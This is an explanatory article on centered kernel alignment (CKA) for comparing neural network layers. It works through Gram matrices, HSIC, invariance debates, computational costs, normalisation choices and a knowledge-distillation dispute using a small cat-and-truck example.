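# Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA): Comparing Neural Network Layers Through Normalised Gram Matrices

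## What it means to compare two layers

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two layers of artificial neurons represent the same inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The layers may belong to the same neural network or to different ones, and they may contain different numbers of neurons. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed this use of CKA in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, taking the formula from older work on kernel methods in machine learning. They wanted to know whether networks of the same design develop the same internal representations when training starts from different random weights, which layer of one design corresponds to which layer of another, and how much the training data matters. Comparing accuracy can't answer these questions, because two networks may label the same photographs equally well using quite different internal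 features.

### Activations and the activation matrix

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. In a typical layer, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to produce a single number, its activation. One photograph therefore produces 512 activations in a layer of 512 neurons. The activation matrix X contains the layer's activations for n examples, with one row per example and one column per neuron. The number of columns, p, is the width of the layer.

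Each column of the table holds one neuron's activations over the whole set of examples. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) defines what a neuron represents as this column. The neuron's outputs for every possible input would describe it completely, but nobody could list them all, and most would be responses to random noise rather than, say, natural images. Because the column covers only some inputs, any similarity score describes two layers *on a particular set of examples*, and another set may give a different score.

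A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image, so its neurons can be counted in two ways. A layer with 64 filters on an 8-by-8 grid can be treated as 4,096 neurons, one for each filter at each position, or as 64 neurons, with each position supplying an extra row. Raghu and colleagues recommend the second method only for comparing two versions of the same layer, because positions in different layers have no natural correspondence.

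The second layer has its own activation matrix, Y. Its width may differ from that of X, but its rows must correspond to the same n inputs in the same order, so that row 17 of X and row 17 of Y come from the same input. These shared inputs are the only link between the two matrices. If X came from photographs of cats and Y from photographs of trucks, a difference between the matrices could be due to the layers or to the photographs, and we could not tell which from the activations alone. Kornblith and colleagues also centre both matrices by subtracting each column's mean, so that a constant offset in a neuron's output does not affect the comparison.

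### Why neurons cannot be paired off

The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so comparing the first column of X with the first column of Y, the second with the second, and so on does not work. If two neurons are swapped along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly the same function. A neuron that detects vertical edges may be the third in one training run and the fortieth in the next.

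One could instead search for the best pairing. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) matched neurons one to one, then one to many, then in clusters. Some core features turned up in every network, but rarer ones did not. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) loosened the requirement further. It counted a group of neurons in one network as matching a group in another if every neuron in either group was, within a set tolerance, a weighted sum of neurons in the other. Even between networks that differed only in their initial weights, it found very little matching in almost all the convolutional layers it examined.

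The networks may still have had much in common. Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks on the same toy problem and plotted the most active neurons of a late layer across the dataset. The curves looked unrelated. They then searched each layer for the weighted combinations of neurons, or directions, that agreed best with the other layer, and those curves almost coincided, apart from a change of sign. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 25 of these shared directions gave nearly the same accuracy as a full 512-neuron layer. A neuron that mixes shared directions with a lot of variation the other network lacks fails the test of Wang and colleagues, which probably partly explains why the two sets of results look so different.

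Width raises a plainer obstacle. If one layer has 64 neurons and the other 128, any one-to-one pairing leaves 64 neurons with no partner.

### Three changes a score might ignore

A useful score therefore has to ignore some differences between X and Y, and much of the disagreement in this field is about which ones. In activation space, each neuron is an axis and each example is a point. For example, a two-neuron layer might place a cat at (5, 0), a dog at (0, 5) and a truck at (−5, 0).

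An **orthogonal transformation** rotates or reflects activation space, replacing X with XU, where UᵀU = I. Suppose a new first neuron outputs 0.6 times the old first plus 0.8 times the old second, and a new second neuron outputs −0.8 times the old first plus 0.6 times the old second. The cat moves to (3, −4), the dog to (4, 3) and the truck to (−3, 4). Every activation changes, but all distances and dot products between the three examples stay the same. Swapping two neurons is a reflection, so a score that is unchanged by orthogonal transformations is also unchanged by reordering the neurons.

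**Isotropic scaling** multiplies all activations of a layer by the same positive number. Doubling them puts the cat at (10, 0), the dog at (0, 10) and the truck at (−10, 0). Distances double, but their ratios stay the same.

An **invertible linear transformation** is a linear change that can be undone. It replaces X with XA, where A is a matrix of full rank. The two changes above are special cases, but these transformations can also stretch some directions more than others. Multiplying only the second neuron's activations by 10 moves the dog to (0, 50) and leaves the other two where they are.

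| Change to the layer | Distance cat–dog | Distance cat–truck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 10 |
| Rotation | 7.1 | 10 |
| Doubling of both neurons | 14.1 | 20 |
| Second neuron multiplied by 10 | 50.2 | 10 |

The cat was originally closer to the dog than to the truck. After the unequal stretch, it is five times as far from the dog as from the truck. The two layers are still identical under a score that is invariant to invertible linear transformations.

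As Kornblith and colleagues point out, a score that ignores both orthogonal transformations (rotations and reflections) and the rescaling of single neurons ignores every invertible linear transformation. This is because the singular value decomposition factors any invertible matrix into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes, and another rotation or reflection.

### The case for keeping unequal stretching

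Kornblith and colleagues base their argument on principal components. The first principal component of a layer is the direction in activation space along which the activations vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. In the example, the first component runs along the first neuron's axis and accounts for 75% of the variance. After the second neuron's activations are multiplied by ten, the first component runs along the second neuron's axis and accounts for 97%. Rotating the activations rotates the components with them and keeps their shares of the variance the same, whereas stretching the axes unequally can change which component comes first.

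Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should stay the same under orthogonal transformations and isotropic scaling but change when directions are stretched unequally. Their main reason is based on gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In a linear model with squared error, each step multiplies the remaining error in the weights along a principal component of the inputs by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the variance along that component and η is the step size, so components with larger variance are learned first. Stretching a direction tenfold raises its variance a hundredfold, and with a small enough fixed step size, learning along it is about a hundred times faster. If training stops early, or if the model has more parameters than the data can determine, the final solution also depends on the scale of the inputs. Kornblith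 and colleagues cite similar results for networks of infinite width.

Training on rotated activations gives the same distribution of training trajectories as training on the originals when the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as independent Gaussian draws.

The other reason is empirical. Kornblith and colleagues trained two networks of identical design from different random weights, plotted the CIFAR-10 test images along the first two principal components of the same layer in each, and found that the plots looked alike. Since distances between examples depend mostly on the large components, those distances are also similar across networks. They appear to be meaningful, since image-generation methods such as style transfer work by measuring distances between activations. A score that does not change when activations are stretched discards this information,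 so it cannot distinguish a pair of networks that agree only in their largest components from a pair that agree only in their smallest.

*Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) gives some independent support. Orthogonal transformations aligned separately trained convolutional networks well in its experiments, which suggests there was little unequal stretching between their representations. All the networks had the same architecture, so the experiments did not test how far this holds between different designs.

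### The case for ignoring it

On the opposing view, it seems odd to let the stretch in the two-neuron example lower a similarity score, because the next layer can cancel it and leave the network's output unchanged. Suppose the next layer computes σ(XW + β), with weights W, constants β and a nonlinear function σ. Replacing X by XA and W by A⁻¹W leaves the product XW unchanged, so the output is unchanged too. In the example, the next layer need only divide its weights on the second neuron by 10.

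Kornblith and colleagues credit this position to Raghu and colleagues, whose method for comparing layers builds on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which ignores invertible linear transformations. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, call this property "especially apt" for neural networks, because a layer's activations typically go through a linear map and a shift before any later use. Wang and colleagues reason that if the columns of X and the columns of Y span the same space, a later neuron can form the same weighted sums from either layer, given suitable weights. On this view, the two layers pass on the same information.

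That argument is correct, but it depends on the next layer's weights changing to compensate. It shows what the next layer could extract from a layer's activations after that adjustment, but not how easily gradient descent would find the adjustment or how those activations group the examples. It also counts a direction with a millionth of the variance as fully as any other, although small errors in the activations could obscure it.

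Proponents of CCA seem to have recognised this difficulty. Before comparing two layers, Raghu and colleagues keep enough of the highest-variance directions to explain 99% of the variance and drop the rest, because they consider many of those to be mostly noise. Morcos and colleagues give more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's original output. Both steps make the comparison depend on the size of each direction, which it was supposed to ignore. Scores that ignore all invertible linear changes also have a purely mathematical problem when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples.

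Whether a comparison should ignore stretching depends on its purpose. There is good reason to ignore it when asking whether two layers make the same information available to a freely retrained linear classifier, but it matters when asking whether they represent the same examples as similar. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes both positions. Kornblith and colleagues themselves call measuring similarity an ill-defined problem, because it is not clear which aspects of a representation a score should measure. CKA reflects their view that stretching matters, and its results need to be read with that in mind.

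### Comparing similarities instead of neurons

If distances between examples survive rotation, we can compare two layers by those distances without matching their neurons. This idea predates its use on modern networks. Edelman (1998), in *Representation is representation of similarities*, proposed that a visual system represents a shape by its similarity to a few reference shapes. He drew on the psychologist Roger Shepard's notion of a second-order isomorphism, in which the similarities among objects correspond to the similarities among their internal representations, though no single representation need resemble its object. In the same year, Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, applied a version of this idea to small neural networks. A decade later, the neuroscientists Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), proposed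 computing a table of pairwise dissimilarities for each system and comparing the tables, because no one knows which unit of a computational model corresponds to which recorded cell or brain-scan voxel. Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating Population-Code Representations between Man, Monkey, and Computational Models*, presented the approach as a way to compare neural codes across species. By 2018, the review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* described it as a tool for comparing artificial networks, with one similarity table for each network or layer.

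The philosopher Paul Churchland argued that a network captures meaning through the positions of points in its activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that there was no way to say when two such spaces, with different dimensions, were the same. Laakso and Cottrell replied that only the distances between points need to match, not the dimensions. They computed the distance between every pair of inputs in each network's hidden layer and correlated the two lists. Shifting, rotating or reflecting a space leaves its distances unchanged, and rescaling it leaves the correlation unchanged, so their measure had the invariances that Kornblith and colleagues argued for two decades later.

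To test it, they trained networks with three hidden neurons to sort light measurements from 627 colour samples into five colour categories. They encoded the inputs in four different ways and trained five networks on each encoding. Networks with the same encoding gave correlations above 0.87. Three of the encodings were already correlated with one another at the input (two of them almost perfectly), so it is less impressive that correlations across these three stayed above 0.8. The fourth encoding numbered the samples in order and was nearly uncorrelated with the others. Its networks' hidden layers still correlated with the rest, though somewhat less strongly. However, the samples were listed by colour, so their numbers gave some information about the category. A second experiment varied the number of hidden neurons, and the hidden layers were again similar.

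Kornblith and colleagues drew on this work when they studied networks with far wider layers. They still built one table of pairwise similarities for each layer, but filled it with dot products between centred activations instead of distances.

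## From activations to Gram matrices to a raw similarity score

To compute the raw score, we make one table of dot products per layer, multiply the two tables entry by entry, and add up the results. A case with four examples and three neurons is small enough to work through by hand.

Suppose the inputs are photographs of a bright cat, a dark cat, a bright truck and a dark truck, in that order. The first layer has one neuron for the brightness of cats and another for the brightness of trucks, so the rows of X are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The second layer has one neuron that responds to brightness in both cats and trucks, so Y is the column (1, −1, 1, −1).

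### Centring and the Gram matrix

The first step is to subtract each column's mean over the examples from every entry in that column. All three columns above already have a mean of zero, so this step changes nothing. If the first neuron's activations were all 3 higher, the rows of X would be (4, 0), (2, 0), (3, 1) and (3, −1). Subtracting the column means, 3 and 0, would restore the original table.

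The Gram matrix of the first layer is K = XXᵀ. Its entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of rows i and j of X, found by multiplying the two examples' activations neuron by neuron and adding the products. The Gram matrix of the second layer is L = YYᵀ.

```
K =   1  −1   0   0        L =   1  −1   1  −1
     −1   1   0   0             −1   1  −1   1
      0   0   1  −1              1  −1   1  −1
      0   0  −1   1             −1   1  −1   1
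```

After centring, an entry is positive when two examples lie on the same side of the layer's average activation, negative when they lie on opposite sides, and zero when they lie at right angles or one of them sits exactly at the average. In K, the bright cat and the dark cat point in opposite directions, and every cat is at right angles to every truck. In L, the bright cat and the bright truck have the same dot product with each other as each has with itself, because the single neuron has the same activation for both. Both tables are 4 by 4, although K's layer has two neurons and L's has one.

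A Gram matrix also gives the distances between examples, since the squared distance between examples i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. The squared distances determine the centred Gram matrix. Replacing Laakso and Cottrell's distance tables with dot products therefore loses no information, but it changes how much each pair of examples counts in the comparison.

Centring can also wait until after the Gram matrix exists. Let **1** be a column of n ones, I the identity matrix, and H = I − **11**ᵀ/n. The product **1**ᵀX/n is the row of column means, and multiplying it on the left by **1** stacks n copies of that row. So HX is X with its column means subtracted. Its Gram matrix is

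(HX)(HX)ᵀ = HXXᵀHᵀ = HKH,

because H is its own transpose. Entry by entry, HKH takes Kᵢⱼ, subtracts the mean of row i and the mean of column j, and adds back the mean of the whole table. With the offset of 3, the bright cat's dot product with itself is 16, its row and column means are both 12, and the overall mean is 9. The centred entry is 16 − 12 − 12 + 9 = 1, as before.

The two forms are interchangeable for dot products, but non-linear kernels depend on HKH, which works even when the activations behind the similarities are unavailable. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Demo code for "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited"* that HKH centres whatever features a similarity function implies, even if there are infinitely many of them.

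### Adding up the agreement

With both tables centred, the unscaled score is the sum of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ over all i and j. This is the dot product ⟨K, L⟩ of the two tables, each read as one long list of numbers. In the example, K has eight nonzero entries, and L has the same value as K at each of them, so each product is 1 and the total is 8.

The other eight entries of L, which are the cat–truck pairs, are multiplied by zeros in K and add nothing to the raw score. The first layer puts the bright cat and the bright truck at right angles, while the second puts them at the same point. This difference doesn't reduce the raw score, but it lowers the result after normalisation, because the formula then includes the size of L.

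A product is negative when two examples lie on the same side of the average in one layer and on opposite sides in the other. Negative products can cancel positive ones but never outweigh them in total, which is easier to see from a second way of computing the same number.

### The same number from pairs of neurons

The identity that Kornblith and colleagues build on is

⟨K, L⟩ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F,

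where the trace, tr, is the sum of a square matrix's diagonal entries and ‖·‖²_F, the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squares of all entries. The blog post *Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in Detail*, by Neha Verma, works through the proof from right to left. It takes only a few steps in the other direction too.

1. L is symmetric, so Lᵢⱼ = Lⱼᵢ, and ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum over i and j of KᵢⱼLⱼᵢ.
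2. For a fixed i, the sum over j of KᵢⱼLⱼᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the matrix product KL. Adding over i gives tr(KL) = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ).
3. For any matrices A and B whose products AB and BA both exist, tr(AB) = tr(BA), since both equal the sum of all AᵢⱼBⱼᵢ. Taking A = X and B = XᵀYYᵀ moves the first X to the end and gives tr(XᵀYYᵀX).
4. XᵀY is the transpose of YᵀX, so this is tr((YᵀX)ᵀ(YᵀX)). The trace of any matrix's transpose times the matrix itself is the sum of its squared entries, here ‖YᵀX‖²_F.

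In the example, YᵀX has one row and two columns. The brightness neuron's dot product with the cat neuron is 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) + 1·0 + (−1)·0 = 2, and its dot product with the truck neuron is also 2. The squares of these two entries sum to 4 + 4 = 8, the same as before.

The left side of the identity is a sum over pairs of examples. It is large when the pairs with large dot products in one layer also have large dot products in the other, which is how *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes the agreement that linear CKA measures. The right side takes the dot product of each neuron in X with each neuron in Y over the examples, then adds up the squares. The sum includes every pair of neurons, so there is no need to decide which neuron in one layer corresponds to which in the other. Squaring also removes the effect of sign, so flipping the sign of the brightness neuron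 would leave the score at 8.

⟨K, L⟩ therefore cannot be negative. Orthogonal transformations of either layer also leave it unchanged, because they preserve every dot product in that layer's Gram matrix.

At one point Verma's post misplaces the transposes, writing the linear score with XᵀXYᵀY inside the trace instead of XXᵀYYᵀ. XᵀX and YᵀY have a row and column for each neuron rather than each example, so their product exists only when the two layers have the same width. Even then, its trace depends on the arbitrary order of the neurons.

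### HSIC and the test of independence

Dividing by (n − 1)² turns the sum into the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)².

Here K and L may be uncentred, since the two copies of H do the centring. The product of the two centred tables, HKH·HLH, has four copies of H, but two are enough. Subtracting means twice is the same as subtracting them once, so HH = H, and the trace rule from step 3 lets us remove the spare copies. By the same argument, centring only one of the two tables gives the right raw score. For example, multiplying the offset version of K, with its entry of 16, by the centred L still gives 8. Normalisation also involves comparing each table with itself, so in practice both need centring.

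For the four photographs, HSIC = 8/9. After centring, the dot product of two neurons divided by n − 1 is their sample covariance, so linear HSIC with the divisor (n − 1)² is the sum of squared covariances between the neurons of one layer and those of the other. The brightness neuron has a covariance of 2/3 with each neuron in X, and 4/9 + 4/9 = 8/9. Some papers divide by n² instead, which would give 1/2 here, but CKA is the same either way because the divisor cancels.

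Arthur Gretton and co-workers proposed HSIC in 2005, well before anyone used it to compare layers, to test whether two sets of variables are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Ordinary correlation detects only straight-line relationships, so they replaced the dot product with a kernel, a similarity function that equals a dot product between features computed from the data. The covariance matrix between those features may have infinitely many rows and columns, in which case it becomes an operator. HSIC is named after the Hilbert-Schmidt norm, which extends the Frobenius norm to operators.

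A sample of independent variables rarely gives a score of exactly zero, so a test needs a threshold. *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (Ramdas and Wehbe, 2014) describes the standard way to find one, which is to keep the rows of X in place, shuffle the rows of Y many times, and recompute HSIC after each shuffle. Shuffling breaks any link between the two tables, so the recomputed scores show what chance alone produces. If the original score exceeds, say, 95% of them, the test rejects independence.

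In the four-photograph example, Y contains two 1s and two −1s, which can be arranged in six orders. Four of those orders give a total of 8 and two give 0. Two thirds of all shuffles therefore match the real score, so 8/9 is no evidence of a relationship between the layers. With so few examples, even unrelated layers often get a high raw score.

Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, in *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, tried the HSIC test on dependent but uncorrelated variables. They drew two independent variables and mixed them by a rotation. The results stay independent at an angle of zero, and their dependence gets easier to detect as the angle grows to 45 degrees. They then added up to three dimensions of noise to each result and mixed the dimensions with random rotations. With a Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off smoothly with distance, HSIC was unreliable at small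 angles but generally detected the dependence as the angle approached 45 degrees. A rival test that sorts the data into bins never detected it in four dimensions, even with 2,048 examples. Gretton and colleagues also replaced the shuffling with a formula for the chance distribution, which performed identically with about a hundredth of the computation.

When comparing layers, a test for independence adds little, because two layers that process the same photograph are both functions of it and will hardly ever be independent. CKA therefore uses the HSIC statistic without the test. The size of the score is what matters, and the theory of independence testing gives much less guidance on how to interpret it. Kornblith and colleagues note, for instance, that HSIC does not estimate mutual information, the usual measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

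### What a score of zero means

HSIC computed with dot products is zero exactly when every neuron in X has zero covariance with every neuron in Y. Any weighted sum of neurons in X then also has zero covariance with any weighted sum of neurons in Y, so a linear regression from one layer can't predict any neuron in the other better than that neuron's mean does. The layers may still be dependent, because zero covariance rules out only linear relationships.

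The gap appears if we replace the brightness neuron with one that distinguishes cats from trucks, with activations (1, 1, −1, −1). Its dot product with the cat neuron is 1 − 1 = 0, and its dot product with the truck neuron is −1 + 1 = 0, so HSIC is zero. Yet we can tell from the first layer whether the photograph shows a cat or a truck by checking which of its two neurons is nonzero. The new neuron's output is the square of the first activation minus the square of the second. No weighted sum of the two activations can reproduce it, because a weighted sum gives the bright and dark versions of a subject opposite values, while the new neuron gives them the same value. The total on the example side is also zero, because the four diagonal products are 1 and the products for the two bright–dark pairs, which each appear twice in the table, are −1.

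*Adaptive test of independence based on HSIC measures* (2019) states that, in general, HSIC is zero if and only if every function in the first kernel's space has zero covariance with every function in the second's. Independence requires zero covariance for all bounded continuous functions. The dot product's space contains only weighted sums of activations, which are far too few functions to establish this. Universal kernels, such as the Gaussian, are rich enough because their spaces can approximate any continuous function. If the four photographs are equally likely, HSIC with a Gaussian kernel gives the cat-or-truck neuron a positive score. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) adds that universality is sufficient but not necessary.

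Zero covariance does imply independence if the activations of both layers together follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, as *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) notes. Real layers are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, many set negative values to zero, which makes their activations non-Gaussian.

A linear score near zero therefore indicates no linear relationship between the layers on these examples. How much this matters depends on why we are comparing them. The score is informative if we want to know what a later layer could compute from X in a single linear step, because no weighted sum of X's features would give the cat-or-truck distinction, although a layer with a nonlinearity could get it easily.

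### Which route costs less

The identity gives two ways to compute the same score, and the resources they need can differ by a factor of ten or more. The example route builds two n-by-n tables. The neuron route builds one table with a row for each neuron in Y and a column for each neuron in X. If both layers have width p, the example route takes about 2n²p multiplications and the neuron route about np². The figures below assume four bytes per number and leave out the activations.

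| Setting | Example route (K and L) | Neuron route (YᵀX) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 examples, width 512 | 102 billion multiplications, 800 MB | 2.6 billion multiplications, 1 MB |
| 500 examples, width 4,096 | 2.0 billion multiplications, 2 MB | 8.4 billion multiplications, 67 MB |

For the raw score alone, the neuron route needs fewer multiplications when n is more than half of p. CKA also requires XᵀX and YᵀY, which triples the neuron route's multiplications, so that route needs fewer only when n is more than 1.5p. This roughly agrees with the advice of Kornblith and colleagues, who recommend the neuron route in their demo code when there are more examples than neurons.

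The neuron route can lose the large advantage shown in the first row of the table when a study compares every layer with every other, as many do. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) separates the computation needed to prepare each layer from the computation needed for each comparison. Once the Gram matrices are in memory, a comparison takes only about n² steps, whatever the widths. If the program stores activations instead, every comparison takes another np² steps. For 50 layers of width 512 and 10,000 examples, there are 1,225 pairs to compare. The example route needs about 2.7 trillion multiplications, most of them to build the 50 Gram matrices, and the neuron route needs about 3.2 trillion. The neuron route still uses less memory, since the stored activations take up about 1 GB and the 50 Gram matrices 20 GB.

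With very many examples, the choice of route usually depends on memory. The n-by-n Gram matrices grow with the square of n, while the work of the neuron route grows only in proportion to n. Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) describe this in *SOTAlign* as a practical advantage of CKA for training with large batches. They train small layers that link an image model to a language model, in batches of up to 32,000 examples. At that size, a single Gram matrix would take about 4 GB.

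The neuron route doesn't need all the activations at once. YᵀX is a sum over examples, so a program can read the data in portions and add up their contributions. It also keeps running totals for the column means and corrects for the means at the end. The result is exact, unlike estimates that average separate scores from small batches.

On the example route, computing tr(KHLH) as written is slow because ordinary multiplication of n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, or a trillion for each product with 10,000 examples. Subtracting row and column means, multiplying entry by entry and summing the products gives the same answer in about n² steps.

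```
raw_score(X, Y):                  # matching rows, n examples
    subtract from each column of X and Y its mean
    if n is larger than the widths of X and Y:
        C = transpose(Y) · X      # one entry per pair of neurons
        total = sum of C[a,b]²
    else:
        K = X · transpose(X)      # one entry per pair of examples
        L = Y · transpose(Y)
        total = sum of K[i,j] · L[i,j]
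    return total / (n − 1)²
```

Running both branches on the same data can help check an implementation. Kornblith and colleagues do this in their demo code with 100 random examples and two layers of ten neurons, where the second layer is a noisy copy of the first. Both branches give 0.55761 after normalisation.

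## Why the raw score grows with layer width and how normalisation removes this

The four photographs gave a raw score of 8/9. If we copy every neuron in both layers ten times, so that the first layer has 20 neurons and the second has 10, the score becomes 800/9, or about 89. The copies give the same outputs as the originals, so every distance between photographs grows by the same factor, √10, and the relative distances stay the same.

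### A sum over every neuron

Each entry of a Gram matrix is a sum over the layer's neurons, Kᵢⱼ = Σₐ XᵢₐXⱼₐ, where a runs from 1 to the width p₁. Replacing each neuron in both layers with ten copies repeats every term ten times, so every entry of K and L grows tenfold and each product KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ grows a hundredfold.

The extra neurons in a real wide layer aren't copies, so the growth is less exact. As a sum of squared covariances, linear HSIC has one term for each of the p₁p₂ pairs of neurons, so

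HSIC = p₁p₂ × (mean squared covariance).

In the example, this is 2 × 4/9 = 8/9. If the neurons in wide and narrow layers have similar scales and covary about equally strongly, the mean stays roughly constant and the raw score grows in proportion to p₁p₂. Two layers of 512 and 4,096 neurons then score about 512 times as high as two layers of 64 neurons each, even if they are no more similar. The score would grow more slowly if each neuron's activations shrank as the layer got wider.

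HSIC also grows with the size of the activations. Tripling the first layer's activations triples every covariance, so HSIC rises ninefold, from 8/9 to 8. But dividing the next layer's weights by 3 would cancel this change and leave the network's output the same.

### How size distorts a search

The raw score's dependence on width and scale matters mainly when we compare several pairs of layers. For example, we often take a layer in one network and look for the most similar layer in another, where the candidates usually differ in both.

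Suppose we search for the best match to the first layer of the example. Its raw score with itself is 8/9, because the squares of the entries of K add up to 8. Its raw score with the brightness neuron is also 8/9, so an identical layer ranks no higher than one that doesn't separate cats from trucks. If the second layer contains two copies of the brightness neuron, its score rises to 16/9, which is higher than the identical layer's.

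The dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For Gram matrices, this gives ⟨K, L⟩ = ‖K‖_F ‖L‖_F cos θ. In a search for the layer most similar to a given one, K is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends on ‖L‖_F cos θ. A candidate with a cosine of 0.3 outranks one with a cosine of 0.9 if the norm of its Gram matrix is more than three times as large. In searches between networks of identical design, Kornblith and colleagues found the corresponding layer 22.2% of the time with linear HSIC and 99.3% of the time with linear CKA.

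### Linear CKA as a cosine

The remedy is to keep only the cosine. For centred activations, linear CKA is

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖_F ‖L‖_F) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F).

The second form follows from the identity ⟨K, L⟩ = ‖YᵀX‖²_F. Replacing Y with X gives ⟨K, K⟩ = ‖XᵀX‖²_F, and taking the square root gives ‖K‖_F = ‖XᵀX‖_F. Equivalently, CKA is HSIC(K, L) divided by the square root of HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L).

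In the example, XᵀX is a 2-by-2 table with 2s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √8, or about 2.83. YᵀY is the single number 4. Linear CKA is therefore 8/(2.83 × 4) = 0.707, which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. After normalisation, the eight cat–truck entries of L affect the score because they increase L's norm.

Multiplying the first layer's activations by any positive number c multiplies K by c². This multiplies both the numerator and ‖K‖_F by c², so the ratio stays the same. Copying every neuron in a layer m times multiplies its Gram matrix by m, which cancels in the same way. With ten copies of every neuron, the ratio is 800/(28.3 × 40) = 0.707, the same as before.

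The raw score is never negative, so neither is CKA. To see why it can't exceed 1, divide each Gram matrix by its norm, so that A = K/‖K‖_F and B = L/‖L‖_F. The squared entries of A add up to 1, as do those of B, and the sum of AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ is CKA. Then

0 ≤ Σ(Aᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ)² = 1 + 1 − 2·CKA,

so CKA ≤ 1. The score equals 1 only if A and B are the same table, which means that L is a positive multiple of K. All distances between examples then agree up to a common factor, and one layer is a rotated or reflected, shifted and rescaled version of the other. (If the widths differ, the wider layer has some directions with no variation.)

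Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, prove the same bounds for any valid kernel. They also require that neither centred Gram matrix is zero. If each neuron in a layer gives the same output for every example, the layer has no variation to compare. Its centred Gram matrix is then zero, and the formula would divide zero by zero.

Linear CKA still responds to neurons that add something new. Suppose we add the cat-or-truck neuron, (1, 1, −1, −1), to the second layer. The raw score stays the same, but the norm of L rises from 4 to √32, so CKA falls from 0.707 to 0.5.

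### Other ways to normalise

We could make the scores of different layers comparable in simpler ways, each of which removes something different. We could divide each Gram matrix by its layer's width, as *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) does before measuring the distance between two layers. We could divide it by its trace, which for centred activations is the total variance times n − 1. Or we could scale each example's row of activations to unit length, which turns the dot products into cosines between examples. The figures below are the sums ⟨K, L⟩ after each normalisation, without the division by (n − 1)².

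| Normalisation | Original layers | All neurons copied ten times | First layer tripled | First layer with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 800 | 72 | 8 |
| Divide by width | 4 | 4 | 36 | 2 |
| Divide by trace | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unit-length examples | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Linear CKA | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 |

Dividing the raw score by width removes the effect of duplicating neurons, but the score still depends on the scale of the activations. That may be what we want if the units are meaningful. For example, the firing rates of biological neurons are measured in spikes per second, and a population that fires three times as strongly as another really is different.

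Dividing by the trace removes the effects of width and scale, but the highest possible score then depends on the layer. If a layer spreads its variance evenly over d directions, its score with itself is 1/d. The first layer of the example has two such directions, so it scores 0.5 with itself, the same as its score with the brightness neuron. A search using this score would favour layers whose variance lies in very few directions.

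Scaling each example to unit length also removes the effects of width and scale, but it erases differences in length between examples. If the two cats had activations of only ±0.1, this step would stretch them to ±1, the same size as the trucks', and lose the information that the layer barely responds to cats. It also usually shifts the column means away from zero, so the activations need centring again. An example exactly at the average has zero length and cannot be scaled. This step can be combined with CKA. Roschmann and colleagues fill their similarity tables with cosines between examples, then consider CKA as one way to compare the tables. They prefer another comparison, partly because CKA pushes the whole of one table towards the other, which they find too strict when the target is only a rough guide.

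In the table, only linear CKA puts the first layer closer to itself than to the brightness neuron.

### A dispute in knowledge distillation

The choice of normalisation has practical effects in knowledge distillation, where researchers train a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Similarity-preserving distillation, an established method, computes a Gram matrix for each network on every batch of images, scales each row to unit length, and penalises the squared differences between the two matrices. Saha, Bialkowski and Khalifa (2022), in *Distilling Representational Similarity using Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA)*, argue that this normalisation, which leaves the columns unscaled and the matrices uncentred, is inadequate. They say that the squared-difference penalty forces the student to copy the scale of the teacher's activations, and they propose 1 − CKA as the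 penalty instead.

Multiplying the whole layer by a common factor doesn't change this method's penalty, so the complaint about scale doesn't hold in that sense. Tripling the student's activations multiplies each row of its Gram matrix by 9, and scaling the rows to unit length removes that factor. The older penalty is also already a cosine penalty, with one cosine per row, because the squared difference between two unit-length rows is 2 minus twice their cosine. The complaint about columns fails too, because CKA doesn't rescale individual columns either. It subtracts means and then divides the whole table by one number.

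The two remaining differences are that CKA centres the tables and that it uses a single cosine for the whole table, which gives more weight to examples far from the average.

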